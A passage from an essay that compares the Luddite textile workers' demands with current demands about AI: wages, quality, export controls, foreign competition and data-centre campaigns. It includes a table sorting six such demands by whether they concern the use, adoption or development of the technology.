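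Wages work in much the same way. Hosiers who cut their rates undersold those who paid properly, and competitors can do the same to a translation agency that pays the full rate for correcting machine drafts. A promise from one employer, however sincere, therefore does little to protect wages unless it covers the whole trade. The Writers Guild could get such a promise because it bargains with all the major studios together. Freelance translators can't easily do this. They are in a similar position to the knitters, who had agreed prices with some hosiers but couldn't hold the others to them.

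The Luddites' complaint about quality also applies to AI products whose flaws buyers cannot easily see. A buyer of cut-up stockings discovered that they were poorly made only after wearing them, and a reader may never discover that a fluent AI summary contains a wrong fact. Workers have less need of a rule on quality where buyers can judge it for themselves, as with an ugly picture, because customers can go elsewhere.

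The government took the machine owners' side in 1812, sending about 12,000 troops into the disturbed districts. AI companies have powerful backers too. Jedlička notes that the present US administration sees the industry as vital to American leadership and military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. But such backing comes with control. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models has a faint precedent in the campaign that Gravener Henson joined in 1833 to keep lace machinery out of France. Supporters of both measures wanted the technology but also wanted to keep it at home.

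Ricardo's warning about foreign competition applies more strongly to AI than it did to stocking frames, because software crosses borders easily. Open-weight models increase this competition, because if a company stopped training, its customers could switch to a foreign model that is free to download.

Rivals might not get far ahead of a company that stopped, because following a leader is easier than leading, but no company wants to take that risk. Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". Ricardo's argument assumed that some other country would always let the capital in, and only an agreement to coordinate in this way would make that assumption false.

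However, foreign competition is a weak argument against many refusals to adopt AI. A primary school that keeps chatbots out of its classrooms will not lose pupils to foreign schools, and a police force has no foreign rivals. Foreign competition threatens trades whose work can be sold across borders, such as translation or film, and frontier AI developers most of all.

### Six demands, sorted

The table applies the sorting question to three demands from the textile districts and three about AI.

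| Demand | What would end the objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the agreed price for work on the frames (Midlands knitters, January 1812) | Paying it | Terms of use |
| Pull down the shearing frames (letter to Mr Smith, Yorkshire, 1812) | Taking the frames out of the trade | Adoption |
| Stop making cut-ups on wide frames (Midlands knitters, 1811) | Keeping wide frames for other goods | Resists: terms of use or adoption |
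| Pay a writer the full fee for working from an AI draft (Writers Guild, 2023) | Paying it | Terms of use |
| Halt the building of data centres (local campaigns, 2026) | Cheaper household electricity, another site, or an end to frontier training, depending on the campaigner | Resists: terms of use, adoption or development |
| Stop improving training algorithms until companies can protect them (Christiano, November 2026) | Good security, and then a way to control the model | Resists: a condition on development |

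The two demands about pay get the same answer, although they were made two centuries apart, and so would most of what unions have asked for since 2023. The demand about cut-ups is harder to settle because the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the knitters' trade.

The distinction between a machine and its use is hard to apply to the data centre campaigns for a different reason, because their members have different objections. A resident worried about her electricity bill and a neighbour worried about superintelligence could each say clearly whether they object to the machine or its use, but their answers would differ, so the campaign as a whole has no clear answer. The objections behind the croppers' letter to Smith might look just as mixed if we could question each of the three hundred men it threatened to send.

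Christiano's demand is the most awkward of the six. Like a demand about terms, it has a remedy, but the remedy applies to the making of the model, and better security would satisfy only part of his objection. The demand also affects use, because companies increasingly use their existing models to improve training algorithms. A company that met his demand would have to forbid its staff that use of its current model in order to hold back the next one.
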